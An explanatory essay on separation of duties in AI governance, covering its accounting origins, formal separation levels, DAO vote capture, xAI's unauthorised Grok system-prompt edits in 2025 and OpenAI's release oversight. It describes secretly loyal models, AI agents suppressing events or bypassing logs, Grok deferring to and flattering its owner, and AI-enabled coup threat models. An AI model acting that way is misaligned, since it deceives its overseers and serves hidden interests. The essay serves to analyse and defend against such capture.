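# Separation of duties in the governance of AI systems: guarding evidence-based decisions against insiders and token holders

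## What separation of duties is and how decisions about AI are captured

Separation of duties is the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or bloc can complete it alone. Banks and armies used it long before computers, and computer security researchers adopted it in the 1970s. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because a few people decide which AI systems reach the public, and they ought to base those decisions on evidence about what the systems can do. Insiders can bypass that evidence. An insider is anyone whose job, office or controlling vote gives them access to an AI system or authority over it, from a junior engineer to a founder with most of the voting shares. Where a network runs on tradable voting tokens, a stranger can become an insider by buying enough of them.

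### One release decision and its five duties

Suppose a company has just trained a language model and must decide whether to sell access to it. One worry is that the model might help an amateur break into computer networks. A test team produces evidence by giving the model 300 hacking tasks and recording how many it completes. A second group checks the evidence by rerunning some of the tests, reading the transcripts and looking for anything the first team left out. The board then compares the results with a limit the company set for itself and decides whether to release the model, delay it or drop it. If the board chooses release, engineers with the right credentials carry out the decision by loading the model onto the servers that customers reach. The fifth duty, setting the rules, belongs to whoever appoints and pays all these people, writes the limit and can amend it.

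The holder of each duty can spoil the outcome in a different way. Testers can choose tasks they expect the model to fail. Checkers can sign without reading. A board can dismiss the results, and an engineer can load a version that nobody tested. The holder of the fifth duty can spoil the outcome in advance by appointing a new head of testing or raising a limit, and every later step will then appear to follow procedure.

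### Origins in accounting and computer security

A clerk who both takes in money and keeps the ledger can pocket a payment and leave it out of the books. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2008), managers must therefore separate the authorizing, processing, recording and reviewing of transactions, and an employee who collects receipts may not reconcile the accounts for those receipts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, sets equivalent rules for federal agencies generally. Under its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which took effect with fiscal year 2026, managers consider separating authority over an operation from custody of the assets and from the accounting. GAO concedes that this reduces but does not eliminate the risk of managers overriding the controls, since two or more employees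 may collude.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) traces separation of duties in computing to Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it "separation of privilege" in 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with the remark that a lock with two keys stays secure after any single accident, deception or breach of trust.

Clark and Wilson gave separation of duties its standard commercial form in 1987, using the example of a purchase. The steps are ordering the goods and recording the order, matching the supplier's invoice to the order, verifying that the goods arrived and fit the invoice, and authorizing payment. Their "well-formed transactions" keep the records inside the computer consistent with one another. Separation of duties keeps those records consistent with the outside world, which a computer normally cannot observe. If different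 people handle the order, the delivery and the payment, more than one of them has to lie to record a fictitious delivery. The records of a model release can also fail to match reality. A file of test results can be complete, signed and tamper-proof while the servers run a different version of the model from the one tested.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned separation of duties into a control that auditors can check. Control AC-5 in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access rights to match. NIST adds that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions, since one person could then grant improper access and erase the record of it.

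People often confuse dual control with separation of duties. Under dual control, which NIST calls dual authorization or two-person control, two authorized people perform the same duty, and both must approve an act before it goes ahead. If two directors approve a release after reading the same summary from the test team, a false summary would mislead both of them, and adding a third approver would not help. Separation of duties would address this by keeping any one team from controlling both the tests and the summary. NIST also advises organizations using dual control to consider rotating the pairs, to make collusion harder, and to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person would endanger the public.

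Least privilege is the principle that each person gets only the access their job requires. It limits the damage a person can do but does not limit how large the job is. If a company defines one post as "test, approve and release", its holder can have exactly the necessary access and still complete the whole task alone. Li and colleagues show how easily least privilege is confused with separation of duties. Some systems stop a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same login session, and vendors and standards bodies have called this a form of separation of duties. The restriction serves least privilege rather than separation of duties, since a user can do half the task under the first role, log out, and log in under the second role to finish it.

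The constitutional separation of powers divides a whole government into standing branches, each with general authority and some means of self-defence, whereas separation of duties divides one task inside an organization that usually has a single head. The same reasoning applies to both. Madison argued in *Federalist, no. 51* (1788) that each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. He added that they should depend on the others as little as possible for their pay, because otherwise their independence in other respects would be "merely nominal". Few companies come near this standard, since the executive who wants to ship the product commonly hires the people who test it. Madison allowed an exception for judges, partly because the office needs unusual qualifications and partly because permanent tenure soon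 destroys their sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. A secure term can therefore restore some of the independence lost when one branch appoints the members of another.

### The formal rule

Formally, a task that needs n permissions is separated at level k, where k is a whole number between 2 and n, if no group of fewer than k people holds all n permissions among them. At level 2, nobody can complete the task alone, and at level 3, no two people can complete it together.

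Li and colleagues apply the rule to the purchase, with separate permissions for order, invoice, goods and payment. The company in their example wants level 3 for the whole task. It also wants level 2 for ordering and paying, so that nobody pays for an order they placed. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorize payments. Bob works in accounting and in quality control, and can process invoices and place orders. Carl, an engineer, can only place orders. Nobody can both order and pay, which satisfies the level 2 requirement. The level 3 requirement fails because Alice and Bob hold all four permissions between them and can complete the task without Carl.

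An organization chart is not enough to determine the level of separation. Li and colleagues insist that a ban on holding two named roles is a means, and whether it achieves level 2 or 3 depends on what each role can do. If one role already carries every permission, no ban on combining roles will help. Checking the level k of a large system is computationally hard in general but quick when k is small. Level 2 only requires checking whether any one staff member holds every permission. For a model release, with perhaps a few dozen people involved, it is harder to list the permissions honestly, including the informal ones, than to run this check.

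The rule also covers only the rights people hold at a given moment, and those rights can change. Suppose Bob places an order, and the company then replaces his right to order with the right to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both rights at once. To prevent this, Li and colleagues propose that the company either keep a history of who did what on each order or clear all open orders before anyone's rights change. The rule would likewise fail to stop a head of testing from joining the release committee while it is still weighing her own results.

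A release that needs four people, one for each of the first four duties, is at level 4 on paper. If the chief executive can give all four jobs to one loyal deputy, or to four loyal deputies, that level is a poor measure of how many people must agree. Li and colleagues recommend checking every proposed change of permissions before it takes effect. This works when the person proposing the change cannot also dismiss the person who checks it.

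### Appointment and the number of approvers

A simple calculation shows how much the appointment of approvers matters. Suppose a release needs the consent of three approvers, and each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly consenting under pressure or bribery. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand decisions.

Now suppose one executive appoints all three, is corrupt with probability 0.05, and when corrupt picks people who will consent to anything. Either the executive is corrupt and all three fail, or the executive is honest and they fail by their own independent weakness:

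0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

The total is about 0.051, fifty times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the appointer, and adding approvers cannot bring it below 0.05, but using separate appointers can. If each approver has a different appointer, and each appointer is corrupt with probability 0.05 independently of the others, a given approver fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and all three fail with probability 0.145³, about 0.003.

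| Arrangement | Probability that every approver fails |
|---|---|
| Three approvers, no corrupt appointer possible | 0.001 |
| Three approvers, one appointer | 0.051 |
| Ten approvers, one appointer | 0.050 |
| Two approvers, each with a separate appointer | 0.021 |
| Three approvers, each with a separate appointer | 0.003 |

Two approvers who owe their jobs to different people are a better guard here than ten who owe them to the same person. The probabilities are invented, and it is generous to assume that approvers fail independently. Approvers in one company read the same reports, own the same stock and worry about the same competitor, so they will tend to fail together even under an honest executive, which makes the number of approvers matter even less. It also matters who appoints and pays an outside auditor.

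Adding approvers also makes it more likely that a good decision will be blocked. Each approver holds a veto, which is the power to stop a decision but not to make one. If three approvers each wrongly refuse a good release one time in ten, independently of one another, at least one of them will block it about 27 percent of the time. Madison distrusted an absolute veto because he feared its holder would lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and would use it treacherously on extraordinary ones.

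### Four ways to take over a decision

If one set of credentials is enough to change a live system, an employee who holds them can bypass the test results and the board's vote. The obvious defence is dual control at the moment of execution. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual working paper, also counts AI agents among the internal threats to an organization that uses them, because an agent may break policy, suppress events or bypass the logs through malice, misconfiguration or error. The agent under evaluation may also be the component that reports on its own actions. Brömme proposes keeping the evidence system out of the sole control of the agents it observes.

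An executive with authority over the reviewers can influence a decision about an AI system without touching the system. The executive can cut the testing period from six weeks to one, choose which findings go to the board, or move a stubborn reviewer to another project. These are all management decisions, and each can have an innocent explanation. GAO calls the general problem management override, meaning that a manager circumvents existing controls.

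A controlling shareholder can influence the evidence without ever giving an instruction about it, because shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, who appoints the testers. Stakeholders can also have leverage without votes. AI companies have tried corporate structures that bind them to a public purpose, but these have weakened under pressure to put profit first, according to a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The pressure came from large stakeholders who control resources the companies cannot do without, such as computing power.

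The last way to capture decisions is through voting tokens. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. A token is a tradable digital unit on such a ledger, and some tokens carry votes. The ledger can also store programs, known as smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts and usually lets token holders vote on them. DAOs have run systems worth billions of dollars, and a few AI projects have adopted or explored the form.

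Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. They do so because giving each person one vote requires a register of people, which a public blockchain does not have. Without a register, anybody could open a thousand accounts and vote a thousand times. Counting tokens removes that advantage, because a thousand tokens give a thousand votes however the owner divides them among accounts. Voting power then depends on wealth, and Allen and colleagues call the method inherently plutocratic.

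Low turnout makes it cheap to control a vote. Imagine a network with 100 million tokens worth a dollar each, where the owners of 6 million normally vote. A newcomer with slightly more than 6 million tokens can outvote all of them. Buying that many costs at least 6 million dollars, but borrowing them for a week at 10 percent annual interest costs about 11,500 dollars, not counting whatever security the lender demands. The borrower returns the tokens before the consequences arrive, and so may avoid the losses that a controlling shareholder who wrecks a company usually shares with everyone else. A bloc may also pay other holders for their votes.

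DAOs have tried several corrections. In quadratic voting, power grows with the square root of the holding, so 10,000 tokens yield 100 votes. But an owner who splits them evenly among 100 accounts gets 10 votes from each, or 1,000 in all, so the lack of a register of persons is again a problem. Conviction voting gives more weight to tokens the longer their owner has held them, which should make overnight borrowing less effective but slows reactions. Delegation lets passive holders lend their votes to someone more attentive, which raises participation but can concentrate power in a few well-known delegates. Many DAOs also keep a security council to protect token holders from a hostile bloc. Its members, themselves a handful of insiders, jointly control a digital wallet and can overturn a vote they suspect of fraud or capture.

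When a DAO votes to spend money held on the ledger, the program can make the payment without anyone's help, but a large AI model runs on ordinary servers, so somebody has to act on the vote. Allen and colleagues report that methods for proving a company trained a model as the voters instructed are still far from usable at the scale of leading models. Until they are, token holders may control the decision while whoever runs the servers remains responsible for carrying it out.

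### Override and capture

An override is a decision that goes against the evidence or expert advice available to the decider, whether or not it is justified. Capture is lasting control of a decision, or of those who inform it, by a party that uses that control for its own ends and against the decision's stated purpose. The two often occur together, but an override does not prove capture.

At the company with the new model, the testers report that the model completed 12 of the 300 hacking tasks, or 4 percent, which is above the company's limit of 3 percent. The checkers confirm the count. The board accepts the result but releases the model anyway, and puts its reasons in writing: hospitals and power companies will use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses, and the directors judge that benefit larger than the added danger. Nobody has falsified the evidence, and an outsider who thinks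 the directors reckless knows exactly which judgment to dispute.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, set out a decision rule that shows where the disagreement lies. Let D be a decision, such as releasing the model, and E the available evidence. The decision is warranted when

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

where Conf is the confidence that the evidence supports the decision, and τ is a threshold that depends on the stakes and on which kind of error would be worse. Test results bear on the left side. They cannot fix the right side, which turns on how bad a successful attack would be, how much good the repairs would do, and whose losses count. Two boards with the same results and different thresholds can decide in opposite ways without either one misreading a number. Srivastava and Sah would leave the threshold to adjudicators who neither produce nor verify the evidence.

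Facts and values do not divide neatly between testers and board, however. Allen and colleagues point out that choosing the benchmarks, the scope of the safety tests and the score that permits release involves both technical and normative judgment. A test team that leaves out attacks on hospitals has made a value judgment before running any tests. And if every override counted as capture, a board could never depart from its experts' advice, and the weighing of risks and benefits would fall to people the company chose for their skill at measurement.

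Deciders can also appeal to values to excuse any decision, so timing and records matter. Srivastava and Sah require deciders to specify the threshold in advance. The board in the example did so, then openly broke its own limit and owes an explanation. Had it raised the limit to 5 percent the day after the results came in, the minutes would show that the model passed. NIST's catalogue includes a control for legitimate exceptions, called audited override. It lets named roles bypass an automated control in circumstances that the organization defined beforehand, such as a threat to life, and the system logs each use. In Brömme's analysis, a recorded approval can support the claim that someone approved a particular thing under a particular policy, but it does not establish that the approval was wise or legally sufficient.

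A single override seldom settles whether capture has taken place. Capture is easier to suspect when the same party gains each time, when the stated reasons change but the result does not, or when testers who reported bad news lose their jobs. A captor who has replaced the testers no longer needs overrides, because the new testers can produce the evidence the captor wants. They can report 2 percent for the next model, and the board will follow that evidence because the checkers will find no error in the count.

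## Grok's unauthorised prompt changes, 2025

In February 2025 and again in May, the AI company xAI announced that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. The February change shielded the company's owner, Elon Musk, from criticism. The May change made Grok bring up a political claim that Musk had helped to spread. After the second incident, xAI promised that no employee would be able to change Grok's instructions without review, a form of dual control.

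These instructions are called a system prompt, a text that the company places before every conversation with a language model and that users normally do not see. The model generates its answer from the system prompt and the user's question together, so a line such as "reply in French" would make it answer every user in French. Changing a model's behaviour by training takes data, computing time and usually a team. The system prompt is short, ordinary text that one person can edit in a minute, and the edit reaches all users at once. Anyone who can edit the live prompt can therefore carry out a decision that nobody else has tested or approved. The effects can also be public, because Grok replies on the social network X whenever a user tags it.

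### The changes of February and May

Days after xAI released its Grok 3 model, users of X found a new line in the system prompt telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin wrote on X that the employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also wrote that Musk had not been involved, that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should because the company kept its prompts open to users. That openness did allow people outside the company to catch the line, but by Babuschkin's own account nothing had stopped one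 employee from adding it for every user.

On 14 May Grok began inserting remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. One user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name, and got the answer followed by a paragraph on attacks against farmers. The same thing happened to users who asked about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour. The genocide claim is unfounded. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, cite South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most are motivated by theft.

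xAI gave its version late the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This broke the company's policies, and whoever did it had circumvented an existing code review process for prompt changes. xAI named nobody, did not publish the altered text and did not explain how the change had got past review.

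Grok's own explanations are not evidence, though many people treated them as such. Grok told Nolan and Smith that its creators at xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the genocide narrative as real, but it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. An outsider cannot tell whether a chatbot is repeating lines from its prompt or composing a plausible explanation from the text available to it, and in either case the chatbot has no record of who edited the prompt file.

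Critics suspected Musk. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the outbursts looked like the effect of a recent patch, and that it would be very bad if those who controlled widely used AIs editorialised them on the fly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a rival of Musk's, mocked the company. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, people had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers for political reasons. These suspicions rested on motive and pattern, and none of these critics produced direct evidence of an order. The circumvented review is equally consistent with an employee acting alone at three in the morning and with an engineer carrying out an instruction from above without waiting for a reviewer. Babuschkin denied that Musk took part in the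 February change, but the May statement neither implicated nor cleared Musk.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

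### Published prompts and the prompt that ran

The first serious test came seven weeks later, when xAI edited the prompt again over the weekend of 4 July, this time in public. One new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison, who follows system prompts closely on his blog, read the published text and guessed that those two lines had caused the problem.

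xAI then blamed different lines. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the trouble to an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, in code upstream of the bot. The update had unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to what Grok received. xAI's staff ran experiments to find which of these did the damage, and picked out three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Together, according to xAI, they led Grok to echo whatever extremism a thread already contained. The update stayed live for 16 hours.

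Willison searched the history of the GitHub repository and found that the line about offending people had never been in it. Anyone who used the May remedy as xAI intended would have studied the wrong text. Willison also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This would help only if the automatic copy included everything that reached the model, including any instructions that other code added.

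In its July statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, xAI said that its standard procedure was to evaluate each new model by itself, then connect it to the bot and test the two together with the bot's specialised system prompt. xAI did not say whether anyone had run these tests on the update of 7 July. If nobody did, the test results described a different version of Grok from the one the public was using.

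Willison quotes the software developer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt update, since a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk partly agreed. In a post of 12 July, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and blamed "garbage" in the underlying model.

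That same week users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said so that it could align with them. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, and published the change. In November Grok again praised Musk to excess, rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, Musk said users had manipulated the bot, and xAI appeared to be deleting the posts.

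In the same month, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI developers and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their leading chatbots. It also found that xAI regularly released the full text, but publishing a prompt cannot prove that the servers use it. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. By April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major laboratory that published its system prompts.

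### When both reviewers have the same boss

Compulsory review would have stopped the February edit, if it happened as Babuschkin described, because a second engineer would probably have questioned the line about Musk and Trump. In May someone bypassed the existing review process, so the useful fix was technical. The server should reject any prompt that a second person has not approved, regardless of who sends it or when.

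The head of the company might instead be the one who wants the line. Two engineers who would each reject it from a colleague may both approve it from the person who sets their pay, and adding a third reviewer from the same company would help little. The server would then record a properly reviewed change. Musk's hours of work on the prompt in July show that edits from the top are ordinary for the reviewers. That work was not improper in itself, since somebody has to decide how a chatbot should behave and a company's leader is an obvious candidate. However, xAI's promise covered what "employees" could do.

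The monitoring team has the same weakness, because its members also work for the leader. Publication is the most effective remedy against a leader's order. It cannot block the order, but it lets people independent of the leader see the result, as they did in February. The July mismatch was therefore more serious than a clerical lapse, because it affected the only one of the three remedies that did not depend on xAI's own staff to raise the alarm. xAI also held the record of what Grok had said, because it owned X by then. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that X seemed to have systematically deleted the replies of 14 May. Much of the public evidence survives because users and reporters took screenshots.

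### Secret loyalties

A published prompt, even an accurate one, covers only one of the ways to steer a model. The Decoder also describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests further training or adjustments to the model's output as possible causes. Grok also draws on live posts from X, so its answers can shift for innocent reasons. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these other controls.

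Training a model to serve one person could be far harder to notice than adding a line to its prompt. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls this secret loyalty. A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing somebody else's interests. The loyalty would lie in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so a reviewer would find no written instruction to object to. The paper's larger concern is that governments and armies will come to depend on such systems, so that one person could seize a state without the consent of soldiers or officials.

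In April 2025, Forethought believed it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because the work took many skilled people and the resulting deception was crude. It expected both obstacles to shrink. As AI systems take over the development of their successors, fewer employees will be able to notice or refuse, and a loyalty in one generation could pass to the next. Outside auditors may also have weaker tools than the company they audit.

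*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes degrees of tampering. Systematic political bias is the least worrying, since an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking the model about politics. Grok's behaviour in 2025 was mostly of this visible kind. A hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances is harder to find, and a model that actively schemes for its master would be the hardest to detect. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody had told the model to defer to its owner, so an auditor who finds a model favouring its owner cannot conclude from this alone that someone instructed it to.

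Forethought considers insiders, above all senior executives, the greatest threat. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, but they also single out executives for scrutiny. A chief executive can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

### Proposed defences

Both reports recommend dividing access to training. Forethought would split development among several teams and have more than one person review all the code. Even when AI systems can do all the development, it would have different groups of people control different stages, so that no executive can direct the whole process alone. Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to authorise any change to the training data, any update to the programs that filter out bad material, and the release of a model.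 They would also divide work on the filters so that no insider understands the complete system. They admit that this gives extra power to the few people who still understand all of it.

Records need protection from the people they might embarrass. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and storage where entries can be added but not altered. The logs should document who approved a release, what testing took place and how the model was supposed to behave. Forethought also proposes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights change. Staff would take it straight after training, keep copies in several safe places and check the running model against it. At least one copy would have to be out of the chief executive's reach so that the check could also detect changes the chief executive made.

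A fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the model since it was taken, but not that the training before that was done honestly. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to compare. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. They also mention that an attacker might swap the system prompt. A fingerprint of the full set of instructions reaching Grok would have exposed the July discrepancy within minutes if someone outside the team had been comparing it with the published text.

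For loyalties already in the model, Forethought proposes outside audits that look for hidden objectives. The auditors would need access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code and its change history, because questioning the model may reveal nothing. If a company refuses such access, an internal team could make the deeper inspection while outsiders make a shallower one, but the internal team would then share a boss with the people it is checking.

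Other rules would bind executives directly. Forethought wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders. Companies might avoid making versions of a model without safety restrictions, or allow access to them only through a channel that logs every use or requires several people's permission. Models should refuse to help anyone get round security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Strong independent boards and legal protection for whistleblowers would give employees a way to report improper orders. For models that a company uses only internally, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes graded levels of access and two dedicated bodies to supervise their use.

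### The cost, and who can remove the controls

Such controls slow development. An engineer who needs two signatures to alter a dataset will run fewer experiments in a week than one at a competitor without the rule. Banerjee and Aarne write that many of their measures significantly reduce productivity, which keeps companies from adopting them, and they ask for research into versions that cause less friction. Forethought also asks for this, partly because a leader who wants to abolish a control will usually say that it wastes time, and that excuse is weaker when the control wastes little time.

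The harder objection is that leaders would have to impose these controls on themselves and could later remove them. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but removing some would require another party's consent. For example, a government cannot change the terms on which it buys AI by itself, and a company cannot switch off government oversight. Other powerful people would resist losing information or a share in decisions. Leaders who do not know who will be in a position to seize power also have a reason to accept limits on everyone. Forethought also argues that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would take an easy chance but would not dismantle safeguards to create one.

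The argument about opportunists is persuasive for small abuses. An executive who must overrule a reviewer, leave a permanent record and explain a mismatched fingerprint may decide that one flattering edit is not worth the trouble. The argument is much weaker for a founder who already controls the board and has time to replace the reviewers one by one. Protection must then come from parties the founder cannot dismiss, but for now the reports mostly recommend such oversight rather than describe existing examples. Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to test the companies' defences and NIST to write security frameworks for AI developers, but the frameworks would be voluntary.

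## OpenAI: who recommends, who decides and who can halt a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole business. Investors could not outvote the directors, who had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, after which most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board.

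Neither the employees nor the investors had a vote. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The directors could have held out, but they would then have controlled a company that had lost most of its staff and alienated its supplier of computing power.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal and found that a breakdown in trust had prompted it, rather than concern about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Two directors who joined the board on Altman's return oversaw the review, and Stokel-Walker writes that what lay behind the dismissal is still disputed. If the finding is right, nobody overrode any safety evidence in November 2023. Even so, the directors' strongest power, dismissing the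 chief executive, proved almost unusable. A board needs a less drastic way to stop a dangerous model.

### From recommendation to release

OpenAI decides on releases under its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sorts dangerous abilities, such as hacking, into High and Critical levels. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release.

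The advisory group checks the evidence and Altman decides, but the group's members work for him, much like the xAI engineers who review a prompt their chief wants. Only the committee is outside his line of command. Altman stepped down from it in 2024, which observers saw as giving it more independence (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024 OpenAI named the other members as Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. All three were directors of OpenAI, and D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat.

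### The agreements with California and Delaware

The committee's powers came from a resolution of OpenAI's board until October 2025, when two state attorneys general made them a condition of the company's restructuring. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its commercial business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from both states, it instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. Delaware's attorney general had standing because she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

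The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the state's terms. Delaware announced a Statement of No Objection the next day, on largely the same terms.

Under clause 2, the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as the foundation keeps a special class of shares called Class N. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that vote for directors. Investors therefore cannot vote in a friendlier board, as they could at an ordinary company. However, the foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. The foundation also has no shareholders, so its directors choose their own successors.

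On questions of safety and security, Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Suppose that delaying a model by two months would cost 500 million dollars and slightly reduce the chance of a serious cyberattack. An ordinary board could weigh the money against the risk, but OpenAI's directors may not count the money. They could still argue that releasing the model sooner would serve the mission, because during a delay a less careful rival might take the lead or patients might wait longer for new drugs. In the decision rule that Srivastava and Sah proposed, the directors would still set the threshold, but the clause limits what they may consider when setting it.

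Clauses 9 and 11 concern the committee, which belongs to the foundation. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would permit the release. Under clause 10, the chair may not be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

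California must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not give the chair a fixed term or limit the board's power to replace committee members, so Kolter lacks the secure tenure that Madison relied on for judges.

The overlap between the two boards is the weakest part of the arrangement. In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. The foundation appoints the company's board, so those nine were largely appointing themselves. If the company's directors unanimously favoured a release, nine of the ten people able to overrule them would already have decided in favour of it. The foundation also owns roughly a quarter of the company, so a delay that lowered the share price would shrink its endowment. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed,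 thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

To address the overlap, the memorandum requires that, within a year, at least one more foundation director serve only on the foundation's board. It also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

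Clause 19 requires the foundation to give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can use that time to demand information, hire experts at the foundation's expense and prepare a court challenge, but the clause gives no veto. The notice requirement does not apply to model releases. Perhaps the strongest protection is clause 27, under which the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework at any time.

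### Two delays and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Within days of the agreements, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, however, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data before the final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback.

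Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the committee's reasons and the timing of the delays remain unknown. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee stopped a dangerous model or merely asked for another week of testing. Because there was no pushback, the testimony also includes no case in which the committee prevailed against a chief executive determined to release a model.

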